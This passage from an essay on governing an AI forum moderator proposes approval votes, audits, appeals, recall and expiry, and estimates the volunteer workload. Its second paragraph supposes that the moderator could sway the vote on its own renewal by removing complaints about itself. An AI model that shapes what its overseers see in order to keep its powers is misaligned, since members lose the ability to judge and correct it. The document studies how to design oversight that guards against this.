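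Verifying results is less of a problem than the rating suggests. An audit can estimate how often reviewers disagree with the agent, even though it can't prove that a particular removal was right. A community could make the agent's renewal depend on that disagreement rate.

Chandra and colleagues leave open what to do about an agent that manipulates the people who vote on it. This is a practical danger with an AI moderator, because it controls what members can read. It could influence a vote without intending to, for example if it over-enforced a rule against insulting moderators and removed complaints about itself just before the vote.

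The model is a set of proofs, and nobody has tried it in a community. Its most useful ideas, an expiry date and a higher threshold for starting than for continuing, don't need a special currency or special chips.

### A design for 50,000 members

Suppose a forum has 50,000 members, 12 volunteer moderators and 1,500 new posts and comments a day. An AI moderator would remove about 40 of these a day, or 3,600 in three months. The table shows one way to govern the AI moderator.

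| Element | Rule | Support | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two weeks' notice, a month of only flagging posts, then a vote that needs 60 percent | Wikipedia's trials and the server operators' wishes | Precedent and opinion; the 60 percent is argument alone |
| Powers granted | Hide posts under listed rules, and grant a limited number of appeals | Bots already made three quarters of removals in Li and colleagues' logs | Good evidence that moderators delegate removals, none that an AI does them well |
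| Powers withheld | Bans, permanent deletion and changes to its own instructions | People made 92 percent of the ban decisions in those logs, and many server operators reserve irreversible actions for people | Practice and opinion |
| Further powers withheld | Removing posts about the agent, and counting votes on it | The risk of an agent influencing its voters | Argument alone |
| Operator | Two named people, whom members elect and can dismiss | Wikipedia's rules for bots, and the capture of its Croatian edition | Precedent and one case |
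| Log | Members can read every action, the full instructions and the model's name | Many subreddits publish logs | Shown to be feasible; effect on conduct unknown |
| Audit | 400 removals every three months, mixed with 200 posts left up | Sampling theory and the experiment on confirmation bias | Strong for the sample size, indirect for hiding the AI's decision |
| Appeals | A person decides every ban appeal, and every other appeal the model would refuse | The weakness of letting a model review itself | Mostly indirect |
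| Recall | Any moderator can return the agent to flagging for three days, and a majority vote ends its powers | Administrators' power to block bots | Precedent for the pause, argument alone for the vote |
| Expiry | Powers end after six months, when the model changes, or when an audit is late | Wikipedia withdraws approval after two years if bot and operator are both inactive | Mostly argument |

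The audit needs a pass mark. If members will tolerate a 5 percent error rate, they should expect about 20 errors among the 400 removals, though the number will vary by chance. They could set the limit at 28 errors and return the agent to flagging if reviewers find more. With that limit, an agent with a true error rate of 5 percent would fail about 3 times in 100, and one with a rate of 10 percent would pass about 2 times in 100.

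Conventional software should enforce the expiry date by withdrawing the agent's permissions, because the operator could forget to do it. The design still can't protect members from an operator who publishes one set of instructions and uses another, though the audit might reveal the pattern. On Reddit, the company could override any part of the design.

### Who would do the work?

The following estimate covers three months. The times are assumptions, and a community could easily find that they are too low.

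| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 600 posts, two reviewers, 2 minutes each | 40 |
| Finding and reversing similar mistakes | 20 errors, 30 minutes each | 10 |
| Appeals against removals | 2 a day, 5 minutes each | 15 |
| Ban appeals | 1 a week, 1 hour each | 13 |
| Doubtful posts the agent flags | 10 a day, 3 minutes each | 45 |
| Instructions, log and members' questions | 1 hour a week | 13 |
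| Report and renewal vote | 10 hours every six months | 5 |
| Total | | 141 |

This is about 11 hours a week, or just under an hour for each of the 12 moderators. They would have handled ban appeals and doubtful posts anyway, so the agent adds about 83 hours of work in total. If they would otherwise have spent 2 minutes on each of the 3,600 removals, it also saves them 120 hours. The net saving is only about three hours a week, which fits Schneider's worry that agents mostly shift effort to managing bots. Members would benefit more from the agent's speed, since it can remove a threat at four in the morning.

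A strong objection to these audits is that nobody will do them, since reading hundreds of mostly correct decisions is dull and the forum runs without it. Volunteers with the time and patience for audits might not have wanted an AI moderator in the first place.

If the agent's power to remove posts depends on the audit, volunteers who skip it will notice within a day, because the agent will go back to flagging and they will have to remove posts themselves. They may then be tempted to approve everything without reading it. To discourage this, the organisers could add some old removals that moderators have already agreed were wrong, and disregard reviewers who miss most of them.

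The moderators could also share the work with members, as Slashdot did. The audit requires 1,200 judgments, so 60 members could each judge 20 posts, which would take about 40 minutes per person. If one in ten accepts, the forum would need to invite 600 people, just over 1 percent of its members. Moderators would review cases with private or illegal material themselves. Members may not know every custom, but their judgments would show whether the agent enforces the rules as members understand them.

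A smaller audit is better than none. Reviewing 100 removals and 50 other posts takes 10 hours and measures a 5 percent error rate to within about 4 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one, but it would easily detect an agent that gets a quarter of its removals wrong. If a community can't spare 10 hours in three months, it should let the agent flag posts and leave the removals to people.
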